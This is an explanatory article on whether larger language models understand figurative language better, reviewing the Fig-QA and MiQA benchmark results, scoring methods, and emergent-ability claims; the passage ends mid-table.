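# Model size and figurative language understanding in language models

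## Figurative language, model size and the human baseline

Figurative language is wording whose intended meaning differs from its literal one. Tong (2026) writes in *Dissecting Incongruity*, a doctoral thesis on metaphor and humor, that up to one word in eight in English is metaphorical. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, therefore process figurative language constantly. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tested whether larger models interpret it better than smaller ones, and whether increasing their size enables them to match people. Both questions need careful definition because "figurative", "larger" and "match people" can each mean several things.

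### Metaphor, simile, idiom and sarcasm

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another. In "He attacked every point in her argument", an example from Tong, the topic is an argument and the verb comes from war. Linguists call the argument the target domain and war the source domain. A simile makes the comparison explicit with a word such as "like" or "as". "My love's like a red, red rose" is a simile, and "my love is a red, red rose" is a metaphor.

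An idiom is a fixed phrase whose meaning does not follow from its words, such as "up in the air" for "undecided". Some linguists call idioms dead metaphors because they think idioms were once live comparisons. Tong distinguishes idioms from metaphors, since experiments suggest that people process them differently. A sarcastic remark means something other than what it states, usually the opposite, and is usually sharp in tone, as when someone who has just come in soaked says "Lovely weather".

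Metaphors also differ in how conventional they are. "Attack" in the sense of "criticize" is a conventional metaphor. This sense is in the dictionary, and few native speakers would notice anything figurative about it. Tong's example of a novel metaphor is "Fear coiled around his heart". The Macmillan dictionary gives "coil" a single sense, a movement of something long and thin, and fear has no length, so the reader has to imagine it as something like a snake. Novel metaphors can become conventional over time. The psychologists Brian Bowdle and Dedre Gentner proposed in 2005 that people understand a new metaphor by comparing its two domains, and that as the metaphor grows familiar they start to treat it as a category they already know, which takes less effort.

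Familiar and new metaphors pose different problems for a system that learns from text. People have written about attacking arguments many thousands of times, so a model can learn that sense of "attack" much as it learns any other. Fear that coils has no such record, so the model has to infer which features of a snake carry over (the tightening and the menace) and which do not (the scales). Even a familiar metaphor can carry more than its dictionary sense. Tong points out that "attack one's argument" has far richer shades of meaning than "criticize one's argument", so a literal paraphrase loses some of the meaning.

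Idioms are nearly the reverse case. Working out an idiom from its parts is little help, but a model can memorize its meaning, and so get a common idiom right without any general skill at interpretation. Memorization alone doesn't show whether a phrase is being used as an idiom, since "up in the air" can also literally describe a kite.

Sarcasm is harder to trace to any particular word. "Lovely weather" is the same string whether or not the speaker means it. Listeners infer the speaker's intention from the situation and tone of voice, but a model reading text has only the surrounding sentences. There is no reason to expect added size to help equally with every kind of figurative language, and a single score can hide a strong result on idioms and a weak one on sarcasm.

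### What model size measures

A language model is fundamentally a text predictor. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of using what such a predictor has learned. The software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example of "preposterous", which might become "prepo", "ster" and "ous". At each position, the model then calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary of usually 30,000 to 250,000 tokens.

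Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates next-token prediction with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The negative natural logarithm of that probability measures how bad the prediction was. It is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.30 for one tenth. For a single word, researchers call this surprisal. Its average over a long text is the loss, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole phrase, so a tester can check which of two interpretations is the more probable continuation under the model.

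A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts and that turn an input into probabilities. In 2023, Chang and Bergen put the usual range at 100 million to 500 billion.

Larger models have usually trained on more text, so if they know more idioms, the extra text may be the reason. In the same survey, the amount of training text runs from about 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. It tends to rise with model size because developers get the most from a fixed budget of computation by increasing the text roughly in proportion to the parameters. The quality of the text matters too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model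 recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. They worked at a tiny scale, up to 10^19 arithmetic operations, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, so the ratio between the two factors may not hold for the largest systems.

Computation is a separate quantity again. For a standard model the operations in training come to roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, as does training one with 100 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Total training compute alone therefore doesn't determine a model's size.

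After this first stage, known as pretraining, developers can use instruction tuning, which trains the model further on examples of requests and good responses so that it learns to follow requests in general. Many also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that people prefer or that pass some check. Either stage can change how a model answers a question about a metaphor without adding parameters.

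The cleanest way to isolate the effect of size is to compare models of one family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer built with similar methods and data. For example, OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, released in 2020, on the same mixture of text, with sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. If the larger versions do better on metaphors, differences in the text cannot explain it. A family comparison does not separate the effect of parameters from that of computation, since each larger version also took more computation to train. But it rules out far more alternative explanations than a comparison between one company's small model and another's large one.

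Such comparisons became harder when leading developers stopped publishing model sizes. OpenAI withheld the parameter count of GPT-4 in 2023, and secrecy is now normal for the strongest commercial models. Developers usually withhold the amount of training computation too, for competitive reasons, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times as much and took this as some evidence that it was about five times larger. That is a reasonable guess, but price also reflects hardware, demand and the seller's margin. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, which the public can download, so controlled tests of size now depend on these models and on older families.

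In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's Claude models, though not their parameter counts, and noted that laboratories rarely share loss data. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also made a claim relevant to model size. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the statement, Kaplan said that algorithmic progress (better methods of building and training models) has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

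Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of about 0.279, yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. Later training probably caused most of that rise. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 had far more reinforcement learning and scored higher (149 against 137). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the two companies measure loss on different text and that the index scores come from different test settings. This weakens comparisons between the companies more than comparisons within either one.

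Loss is a different measure from size, and the index does not test metaphor, but the figures are still a reason not to credit size with every improvement in a new model. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, supports the same caution. It estimates that each year developers need around six times less training computation to reach the same capability. If that rate held for three years, they would need 216 times less. When a model from 2026 interprets sarcasm better than one from 2023, its parameter count is only one of several possible explanations, and often nobody outside the company knows that count.

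### Tests, chance and people

Researchers test models under three main conditions. A zero-shot prompt contains the task and no worked examples. A few-shot prompt adds solved examples, from one to about a hundred by Chang and Bergen's account, without changing the model's parameters. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models often score higher, but Chang and Bergen warn that they can learn accidental patterns that link wording to the right label in a particular data set. For example, a model might learn that the correct paraphrase tends to be the longer one. A gain from size under one condition may shrink or vanish under another.

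Any accuracy figure needs two reference points. The lower one is chance level, the accuracy of random guessing. If an item offers "I love my job" and "I hate my job" as readings of "My job is a dream", a sentence that Tong takes from an earlier test set, a guesser has a 50% chance of being right. Fig-QA, a widely used test of metaphors and similes, also gives two options per item, so its chance level is 50%. With four options, it is 25%. When the correct answers are unevenly distributed, a program can score above chance level without understanding the text. If 70% of the remarks in a sarcasm test are sincere, a program that always answers "sincere" scores 70%.

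The upper reference point is the human baseline, the score of a group of people on the same items. This score depends on who is tested, how their answers are combined, and which items are included. Paid volunteers who hurry through a hundred questions will score lower than linguists who take their time, and the average person will usually score lower than the majority vote of ten people. If the designers removed every sentence on which their annotators disagreed, the human score will be close to 100% partly for that reason.

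Comparing a model's score with both chance and the human score shows how far the model has come. If people score 95% on a two-option test and a model scores 70%, the model has covered 20 of the 45 points between chance (50%) and the human score, or 44%. Dividing 70 by 95 gives about three-quarters, which overstates the model's progress because it includes the points that guessing would earn.

### What closing the gap can mean

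Most claims that a model has "closed the gap" with people mean that its percentage accuracy matches the human baseline. This is the easiest sense to measure, but also the easiest to overinterpret. If the test is simple enough for both to score 98%, the match may show only that the test lacks hard items.

A model and people who are equally accurate may also make different kinds of errors. If each gets 90 of 100 items right and their errors are unrelated, on average only one of the model's ten errors will be on an item that people also get wrong. Designers can build tests to expose such differences. Tong's Metaphor Understanding Challenge Dataset has more than 10,000 paraphrases of metaphorical sentences, along with 1,500 items that include a deliberately bad paraphrase to check whether a model interprets the metaphor or merely picks a word of similar meaning. For "He attacked every point in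 her argument", a bad paraphrase might replace "attacked" with "ambushed", which is close to the military sense of "attacked" but which a person who understood the sentence would seldom choose.

The most demanding sense is performing as well as people on unfamiliar material. People can usually find some meaning in a newly coined metaphor. A model may score well because the test sentences were in its training text, and once researchers post a test online, later models may train on both the questions and the answers. Novel metaphors are the natural material for testing this, provided they are new to the model. This sense matters especially for the effect of size, because a larger model can store more of its training text. On common idioms and conventional metaphors, better recall can raise the score with every increase in parameters, and the resulting curve would look the same as one produced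 by better interpretation.

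## Comparing sizes without examples

*Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2022) introduced Fig-QA, a test made of newly collected comparisons that models are unlikely to have memorized. Its zero-shot results are still a clear example of accuracy on figurative language rising with model size.

### How Fig-QA works

Liu and colleagues paid American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 33 cents for each pair of sentences. The two sentences had to begin the same way but have opposite or very different meanings, and workers also wrote a literal version of each. The instructions asked for rare or creative comparisons that a reader would still understand easily. Workers who got stuck could use three random words on the screen as a starting point. They produced 13,324 sentences. Three of the researchers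 checked these by hand and discarded those that made no sense (such as "He was resourceful like toilet paper"), were unreadable, or broke the format. That left 10,256, of which 1,146 form the test set.

In one pair, a meteor is as bright as New York City in the first sentence and as bright as coal in the second. Both sentences have the same two options, that the meteor was very bright or that it was not bright at all, so the right answer to one is the wrong answer to the other. The format comes from the Winograd schema, an older kind of commonsense test. If a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, "it" is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. Pairing opposites makes it harder to score well by word association, since a program that links "bright" with "very bright" gets the city sentence right and the coal sentence wrong.

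Fig-QA covers only part of figurative language. In *As Easy as Rocket Science*, Owers, Simpson and Lewis (2026) classified 79% of 9,110 Fig-QA sentences as similes, using a simple rule that looks for "like", "as" or a phrase such as "the speed of". Asking for rare wording should also have kept out most idioms. Some sentences are sarcastic, such as the one about coal, or one in which a dull girl is as bubbly as still water. Liu and colleagues also labeled the knowledge each test sentence requires. About 68% depend on properties of ordinary objects, 28% on how people feel and behave, and 17% on American culture, with some sentences in more than one group.

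For the human baseline, ten volunteers aged 20 to 29, mostly graduate students, took the test. Half were native English speakers. Each answered about 115 items, with the two halves of every pair kept apart, and together they got 94.42% right, or 95.39% excluding items they marked as unsure. Only one person answered each item, so this is an average individual's score, not a majority vote. Unlike the models, the volunteers saw both paraphrases before choosing.

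### Likelihood scoring on one pair

In likelihood scoring, the tester never asks the model a question. Call the sentence about New York City x₁ and the one about coal x₂. Call "The meteor was very bright" y₁ and "The meteor was not bright at all" y₂. For x₁, the tester feeds the model two strings, x₁ followed by y₁ and x₁ followed by y₂, and compares their probabilities:

P(y₁ | x₁) = P(x₁, y₁) / (P(x₁, y₁) + P(x₁, y₂))

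The result is the model's preference for the correct paraphrase, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model gets the item right if the result is above 0.5, which happens exactly when the correct string has the higher probability.

Length complicates the comparison. Every extra token multiplies in another number below one, so longer strings tend to come out less probable whatever they mean. Suppose one paraphrase has two tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, and the other has four with a probability of 0.2 each. The products are 0.01 and 0.0016, and the shorter paraphrase wins although each of its words is the less expected. The usual remedy is to take the Nth root of the product, where N is the number of tokens:

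normalized P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

This gives 0.1 for the short paraphrase and 0.2 for the long one, so the long one is chosen. Liu and colleagues used normalized probabilities, though in early trials normalizing made only a marginal difference to accuracy.

The numbers in this meteor example are invented. With New York City in the sentence, suppose the model gives "very bright" a normalized probability of 0.060 and "not bright at all" 0.040. The preference for the right answer is 0.060 / 0.100, or 0.60, so the model scores a point. With coal, suppose the probabilities are 0.054 and 0.046. The right answer is now "not bright at all", and its share is 0.46, so the model scores nothing. Changing New York City to coal raised that answer's share from 0.40 to 0.46, which is the right direction but not enough to change the model's choice.

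Simply joining the two sentences gives the model no hint that the second explains the first. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried putting "that is to say" between them, and accuracy rose by one or two points. The main results below leave the phrase out.

### Accuracy from GPT-2 to GPT-3

The models were GPT-2 (117 million parameters), GPT-neo (1.3 billion) and the four versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold as Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. OpenAI didn't say at the time how large each of the four was, so EleutherAI, the open research group that built GPT-neo, estimated their sizes. It ran them on standard tests and matched the scores to those in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which lists results by size. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right continuation of a passage, Ada scored 43.4%, close to the 43.6% OpenAI reported for its 350-million-parameter version. Babbage, Curie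 and Davinci matched the versions with 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. EleutherAI called the match suggestive but not conclusive.

| Model | Parameters | Zero-shot accuracy | Share of the distance from chance to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.117 billion | 53.93% | 9% |
| GPT-neo | 1.3 billion | 56.89% | 16% |
| GPT-3 Ada | 0.35 billion (estimate) | 59.08% | 20% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion (estimate) | 62.91% | 29% |
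| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion (estimate) | 65.35% | 35% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion (estimate) | 68.41% | 41% |
| People | | 94.42% | 100% |

Among the GPT-3 models, accuracy rose with every increase in size. The largest model was still 26 points less accurate than the human volunteers, which put it about two-fifths of the way from chance to human accuracy.

Larger models do not always score higher when the models come from different developers. Ada beat GPT-neo by 2.2 points with roughly a quarter of the parameters. Some of that gap may be chance, since the 95% margin of error for a score near 60% on 1,146 items is almost three points either way. Babbage, which is about the same size as GPT-neo, beat it by six points, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. Training text is an obvious possible explanation. Liu and colleagues list 800 gigabytes for GPT-neo and 45 terabytes for GPT-3,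 although the second figure describes a raw collection that OpenAI filtered heavily before training.

The result for RoBERTa, an older model with about 350 million parameters, is even harder to explain by size. Models of its type can't score a whole sentence in the way described above, so Liu and colleagues first trained it on a different commonsense test and then gave it Fig-QA. It scored 66.18%, ahead of Curie. This isn't strictly zero-shot, but it does mean that some training in choosing between two options more than made up for Curie having 19 times as many parameters.

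The researchers also ran the test backward, giving each model the literal sentence and scoring the two figurative ones. GPT-2 fell to 52.18%, GPT-neo to 54.36% and Curie to 58.46%. Curie, the largest model, still did best, although its score dropped seven points.

### The gain per tenfold increase

Liu and colleagues did not report how quickly accuracy rises with model size, but their scores and the estimated sizes give a rough rate. From Ada to Babbage, the parameter count grows from 0.35 to 1.3 billion, a factor of 3.7. The base-10 logarithm of 3.7 is 0.57, so this is 0.57 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. Accuracy rises by 3.83 points, or 6.7 points per tenfold increase. The same calculation gives 3.4 points from Babbage to Curie and 2.2 from Curie to Davinci, so the gain per tenfold increase shrank with each step up in size.

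The decline doesn't depend on the exact sizes. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) lists the GPT-3 models it used through OpenAI's service at 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. With those sizes, the gains would still fall, from 9.7 to 8.5 to 2.7 points, and Ada's better performance than GPT-neo would no longer be puzzling because Ada would be the larger model. The smaller estimates are probably right, however. In *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the company's own index as giving Davinci 175 billion parameters, Curie 6.7 billion and Babbage 1 billion, with no entry for Ada.

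Extending the line to the human score does not give a useful forecast. At 2.2 points per tenfold increase in parameters, closing the remaining 26-point gap would take another twelve such increases, or a model with about 10²³ parameters, which is unlikely ever to be built. The calculation assumes a constant rate, but the rate fell at every step. It also rests on four scores that each have a margin of error of almost three points, and it assumes that only the number of parameters will change.

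Later results show that the forecast would have been badly wrong. Owers and colleagues scored two instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 and 405 billion parameters, on Fig-QA by likelihood. With only a space or a line break before the paraphrase, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 66.9%, or about 2.3 points per tenfold increase in size, similar to GPT-3's last step. With a linking phrase such as "In other words", it rose from 70.6% to 74.1%, twice that rate. The larger model, 2.3 times Davinci's estimated size, matched people when it could see both options.

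The scoring method may therefore explain much of the flat curve. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, found the same contrast in a much larger sample. They tested 95 open-weight models, from 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on 88,910 multiple-choice questions that were not chosen for figurative language. They turned every answer option into a statement and checked whether the model gave the true statement the highest probability per token. Accuracy on this measure rose slowly with size and leveled off well below the best prompted results. When the models were prompted with the question and its options, accuracy rose steeply with size. Small models did worse when prompted than when scored by likelihood, and large ones did far better. Fig-QA's scoring differs slightly because the model sees the figurative sentence first, but it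 also never shows the model the alternatives.

*Language Models and the Magic of Metaphor* (Mazzoli, Suozzi and Lebani, 2025) reports the same slow improvement in a family of models whose sizes are public. The study asked about 120 adults to explain 140 metaphors from debates in the Italian parliament. A model scored a point when it gave a person's explanation at least as high a probability as each of two false ones, a literal reading and the opposite of the usual meaning. Chance was 33%. The Minerva models, trained from scratch with at least half their text in Italian, scored 43% at 350 million parameters, 45% at 1 billion, 46% at 3 billion and 47% at 7 billion. That is about three points per tenfold increase in parameters. The training text also grew 35-fold from the smallest model to the largest, so parameters may not account for all of the gain.

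In the Italian results, the gain came from larger Minerva models rejecting the opposite meaning more often. Mazzoli and colleagues could not rule out that the three larger models were choosing at random between a person's explanation and the literal reading, which for "bureaucratic elephant" was something with a long trunk. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that other researchers had adapted to Italian scored 40%, below the smallest Minerva.

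### The answer's own probability

Likelihood scoring can favor a paraphrase because it is a more common sentence, as the meteor example hints. If "The meteor was very bright" is the more probable paraphrase before the comparison is added, the model may choose it even when the comparison implies otherwise.

For each item, Liu and colleagues took the probability the model gave a paraphrase after the figurative sentence, P(y | x), and the probability it gave the paraphrase alone, P(y). They compared the two using Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, as they would be if the figurative sentence made no difference. The correlation was 0.81 for GPT-2, 0.79 for GPT-neo and 0.74 for GPT-3, so the models' rankings depended more on the paraphrase itself than on the figurative sentence. GPT-3 has far more parameters than GPT-2 and was trained on far more text, but its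 correlation was only 0.07 lower.

Holtzman and colleagues describe a related problem with ranking answers by probability. A model spreads its probability over every string it could produce, including many ways of saying the same thing. Their example asks what someone who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the only sensible option listed is "Whirlpool bath". The model may well put most of its probability on "Bathtub", a correct answer that isn't on the list. The correct option can then rank below a wrong one with more common wording.

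Their correction divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | neutral lead-in)

For a question about causes, the lead-in might be the word "because". With the correction, an answer scores well if the question makes it much more probable than the lead-in alone does. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with four options, the correction raised the smallest GPT-3 model from 27.2% to 42.8% and the largest from 43.8% to 58.0%, compared with length-normalized scoring. For the smallest model, the correction therefore added about as much accuracy as moving to the largest model without it. On HellaSwag, however, it cut the largest model's score from 77.2% to 53.5%. The Fig-QA figures in the table include no such correction, so they may understate what the models could do. Whether they understate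 it more for small models than for large ones is unknown.

### Scoring by pairs

Fig-QA's questions come in near-identical pairs, so scoring them by pair can catch a model that relies on the answer's own probability. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed this group scoring for Winograd schemas in *Back to Square One*. Each group of near-identical items gets the score of its worst member, so a pair earns a point only if both answers are right. Random guessing gets both right 25% of the time, compared with 50% for single items. After training on WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd-style questions, RoBERTa scored 71.49% on the set's development items individually and 58.45% by pairs.

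The drop was far steeper on Fig-QA. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues report that GPT-2 got both twins right in 6.63% of pairs, GPT-neo in 10.3% and Curie in 17.4%, compared with 89.7% for people. The models scored well below the 25% expected from random guessing, which a preference for the more common paraphrase would explain. A model that always chose the more common paraphrase would give the same answer to both twins and get exactly one right, so it would score 50% on single sentences and zero on pairs. GPT-2 came close to this pattern, with 53.93% on single sentences and 6.63% on pairs.

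Curie's sentence and pair scores are inconsistent. If it got 65.35% of 1,146 sentences right, it made 397 errors. Even if every error fell in a different pair, 176 of the 573 pairs, or 30.7%, would be entirely right, but the appendix gives 17.4%. The zero-shot figures for GPT-2 and GPT-neo are inconsistent in the same way by smaller amounts, while the human figures are consistent. The pair scores probably come from a separate run or a slightly different way of scoring. The order of the models and their large gap from people are safe to use, but the exact percentages are not. On either number for Curie, size had helped with pairs, but the model still failed to get both sentences right in most of them.

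Davinci's free answers were just as inconsistent. Liu and colleagues gave it a tenth of the test sentences, each followed by "That is to say", and had it write four continuations for each. Three of the researchers judged 50.8% of the continuations correct, or 63.9% excluding those that merely repeated the comparison. At least one of the four was right for 78.1% of the sentences, but all four were right for only 19.3%, and for 37.7% the continuations contradicted one another. After a sentence about a man with the swimming ability of a pack of dolphins, one continuation was that he had none. The researchers tried this only with the largest model, so the results give no information about the effect of size.

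### Other model families and bodily verbs

The Fig-QA results on size so far come mainly from GPT-3. Wicke (2023), in *LMs stand their Ground*, reran the test with a small and a larger version of four kinds of model, adding Meta's OPT and EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The study used sentences from Fig-QA's training and development sets and put "that is to say" between each figurative sentence and its paraphrase.

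| Models | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 59.4% (0.35 billion) | 66.7% (175 billion) |
| OPT | 56.1% (0.35 billion) | 62.7% (13 billion) |
| GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX | 53.5% (0.125 billion) | 64.8% (20 billion) |
| GPT-2 | 59.7% (0.355 billion) | 60.6% (1.5 billion) |

The larger version scored higher in every comparison, though GPT-2's gain of 0.9 points is too small to mean much. The gain per tenfold increase in parameters, calculated as before, varied considerably across families: 1.4 points for GPT-2, 2.7 for GPT-3, 4.2 for OPT and 5.1 for the GPT-Neo pair. GPT-NeoX came within two points of GPT-3 with about a ninth of its parameters.

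Wicke mainly wanted to know which sentences the models got right. People learn many of their first concepts through their bodies, and some linguists think that metaphors build on that experience. A language model has no body, so one might expect it to struggle when a comparison depends on a physical action. To test this, Wicke used ratings from an earlier psychological study, in which 67 students at the University of Calgary rated 687 English verbs from 1 to 7 for how much their meaning involves the human body. "Dance" has a rating of 6.50 and "fade" has 2.36. Software picked out the verbs in each Fig-QA sentence and matched them to the ratings, averaging the ratings when a sentence had several verbs. This left 1,438 sentences with a rating.

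Contrary to expectation, sentences with more bodily verbs were, if anything, slightly easier for the models. The correlation between a verb's rating and a correct answer was positive in every model. It was statistically significant in all four larger models (0.056 for GPT-3 and OPT, 0.069 for GPT-2 XL and 0.073 for GPT-NeoX), but among the smaller ones it was significant only in the smaller GPT-3 model (0.062). Wicke concluded that the effect appears reliably above about a billion parameters.

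Bodily verbs tend to be short, common and concrete, and children learn them early. Any of these traits might explain the result instead, by making a sentence easier. Wicke estimated how concrete each verb was in its sentence and found no significant correlation with accuracy in any model. Age of learning, word frequency and word length did not predict accuracy either. These measures overlapped little, so their effects could be separated.

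The effect is still tiny. A correlation of 0.073 explains about half a percent of the variation in whether the model was right. For the small GPT-3 model, bodily rating, age of learning, frequency and length together explained 0.4%. With 1,438 sentences, the margin of error on each correlation is about 0.05 either way, so the gap between 0.033 for small OPT and 0.056 for large OPT could easily be noise, even though only the second passes the usual significance threshold. In GPT-3, the smaller model had the stronger correlation. Running eight tests also makes a false positive more likely, and only GPT-NeoX still passes if the threshold is divided by eight to correct for this.

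Wicke explains the result by saying that metaphors built on bodily action are well established in the language, so a model with enough capacity learns them from text alone. That may be true, but the study judges how established a word is by its frequency and the age at which people learn it, and neither had a detectable effect on accuracy.

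## Few-shot prompting and sudden jumps with size

On the unfamiliar comparisons in Fig-QA, GPT-3's accuracy rose by a few points with each increase in size. By contrast, on *MiQA*, a test of familiar metaphors from the same year, models with up to 8 billion parameters did little better than chance, while the two largest came close to human accuracy once the prompt included a few solved examples (Comșa, Eisenschlos and Narayanan, 2022). Researchers call abilities that appear only in larger models "emergent". Since 2023 they have argued over whether such jumps reflect a real change in the models or only the way ability is measured.

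### How MiQA works

The name stands for Metaphorical Inference Questions and Answers. The three Google researchers started from a 1997 list of 100 "primary" metaphors by the linguist Joseph Grady. These conventional metaphors, which children learn early, link something people sense directly, such as size or warmth, to something abstract, such as importance or affection. For each metaphor the researchers wrote one or two sets of four sentences, 150 sets in all.

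One set pairs the metaphorical statement "I see what you mean", which implies "I understand you", with the literal statement "I see what you are pointing at", which implies "My eyes are working well". In the "implies" question, the model chooses whether "I see what you mean" could imply "My eyes are working well" or "I understand you". A model that takes "see" literally will choose the first. In the "implied-by" question, the model chooses which of the two statements implies "My eyes are working well".

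This makes 300 questions, half of each type. A model that always chose the figurative option would get every "implies" question right and every "implied-by" question wrong, so it would score 50%, which is chance level.

Unlike in Fig-QA, the prompt contained both options along with the question, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to each option as its answer. For each model, they tried several wordings of the prompt and kept the one with the best zero-shot score, which probably inflates the zero-shot results a little. They then put one or five randomly chosen questions, with correct answers, before each test question. The human baseline came from 15 adult volunteers who spoke English as a first or second language.

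### Accuracy with zero, one and five examples

Google built the PaLM family of models in 2022. The GPT-3 model sizes are EleutherAI's estimates. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent with zero, one and five examples.

| Model | Parameters | "Implies" (0 / 1 / 5) | "Implied-by" (0 / 1 / 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 0.35 billion | 52.3 / 49.0 / 51.3 | 53.0 / 53.0 / 46.3 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 50.7 / 51.0 / 51.3 | 50.7 / 50.3 / 52.0 |
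| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 50.7 / 57.3 / 55.7 | 55.0 / 53.7 / 50.0 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 89.3 / 97.7 / 98.7 | 77.3 / 88.0 / 95.7 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 54.0 / 51.3 / 51.0 | 51.0 / 57.7 / 55.3 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 53.7 / 62.0 / 66.3 | 53.0 / 58.0 / 65.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 89.7 / 97.0 / 96.3 | 71.3 / 84.7 / 92.3 |
| People | | 99.6 | 96.4 |

With no examples in the prompt, every model up to 62 billion parameters scored between 50% and 55%, and the two largest scored between 71% and 90%. Adding examples widened the gap, because models with 8 billion parameters or fewer did not improve reliably. PaLM 62B gained about 12 points on each type of question, and the two largest models gained 18 to 21 points on the "implied-by" questions, where they had the most room to improve. With five examples, Davinci covered about 98% of the distance from chance to the human score on both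 types.

People also found the "implied-by" questions harder, but by only three points, compared with 18 points for the largest PaLM model without examples. Comșa and colleagues tested whether the model simply preferred figurative statements, which are right in "implies" questions and wrong in "implied-by" questions. They gave PaLM 540B two control prompts, one without the options and one with an unrelated question. Its accuracy stayed between 43% and 59%, even with examples, so a general preference for one kind of statement cannot explain scores above 90%.

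The controls do not show why the small models failed. MiQA requires a model to understand a question with listed options, tell a metaphorical statement from a literal one, and draw a commonsense conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that a single accuracy figure cannot separate these skills. Curie scored 51% on MiQA but 65% on Fig-QA, whose comparisons are less familiar than "I see what you mean", so the question format probably lowered its MiQA score. Small models in the comparison by Bondielli and colleagues also struggled with listed options. Even the DeBERTa models, which have at most 304 million parameters, scored about 80% on "implies" questions after training on other inference tasks.

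The researchers also gave PaLM 540B an open-ended version, in which it had to write its own answers. Each of the 150 questions paired a metaphorical statement with what its literal counterpart would imply. Asked whether "I am sticking to my plans" could imply "I am using an adhesive", the model answered that it meant not changing one's plans, which the researchers marked correct. Asked whether "I have to move ahead with my project" could imply that a trolley could help, it suggested a reference to the trolley problem, which they marked wrong. The researchers graded the answers themselves, giving half a point for ambiguous ones, and their agreement was only moderate (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

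The model scored 71.7% with no examples, 73.1% with one and 88.9% with five. The researchers did not test people on this version but expect people would score almost perfectly. Every question had a false implication, so a model that always said "no" would also have scored well. The examples mixed true and false implications, which makes it less likely that they simply taught the model to say "no", but the test questions cannot rule this out.

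### Why examples barely helped on Fig-QA

Liu and colleagues also tried few-shot prompts on Fig-QA. They put randomly chosen comparisons, each followed by its correct paraphrase, before the pair under test. They found this generally ineffective, and it helped less than the linking phrase "that is to say".

The difference in scoring is a likely reason. A MiQA example shows the model how to answer a question with two options, while a Fig-QA example shows only that a plain sentence follows a figurative one. In Fig-QA the model still scores the two paraphrases separately and favors the more common sentence. The type of metaphor may matter too. A few examples can prompt a model to use a familiar figurative sense of "see", but they do not supply the knowledge needed to work out a new comparison.

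The same step from Curie to Davinci added 38.6 points on MiQA's "implies" questions without examples in the prompt, but only 3.1 points on Fig-QA. A sudden improvement in figurative language understanding as a whole should have raised both scores sharply.

### Figurative tasks in BIG-bench

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made the idea of emergent abilities prominent. It treated a task as emergent if models score near chance up to some size and well above chance beyond it. Much of its evidence came from BIG-bench, a collaborative suite of 210 language-model tasks. Two members of Wei and Tay's team sorted these tasks by hand according to how scores changed with size.

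Jason Wei, the lead researcher, later published a longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. It includes 67 BIG-bench tasks, nine of which concern figurative language or proverbs. LaMDA, which appears below, is another family of Google models.

| Task | What the model has to do | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of speech detection | Name the kind of figurative language in a sentence | GPT-3, 175 billion |
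| Irony identification | Decide whether a text is ironic | LaMDA, 137 billion |
| Swahili-English proverbs | Match a Swahili proverb to an English one | LaMDA, 137 billion |
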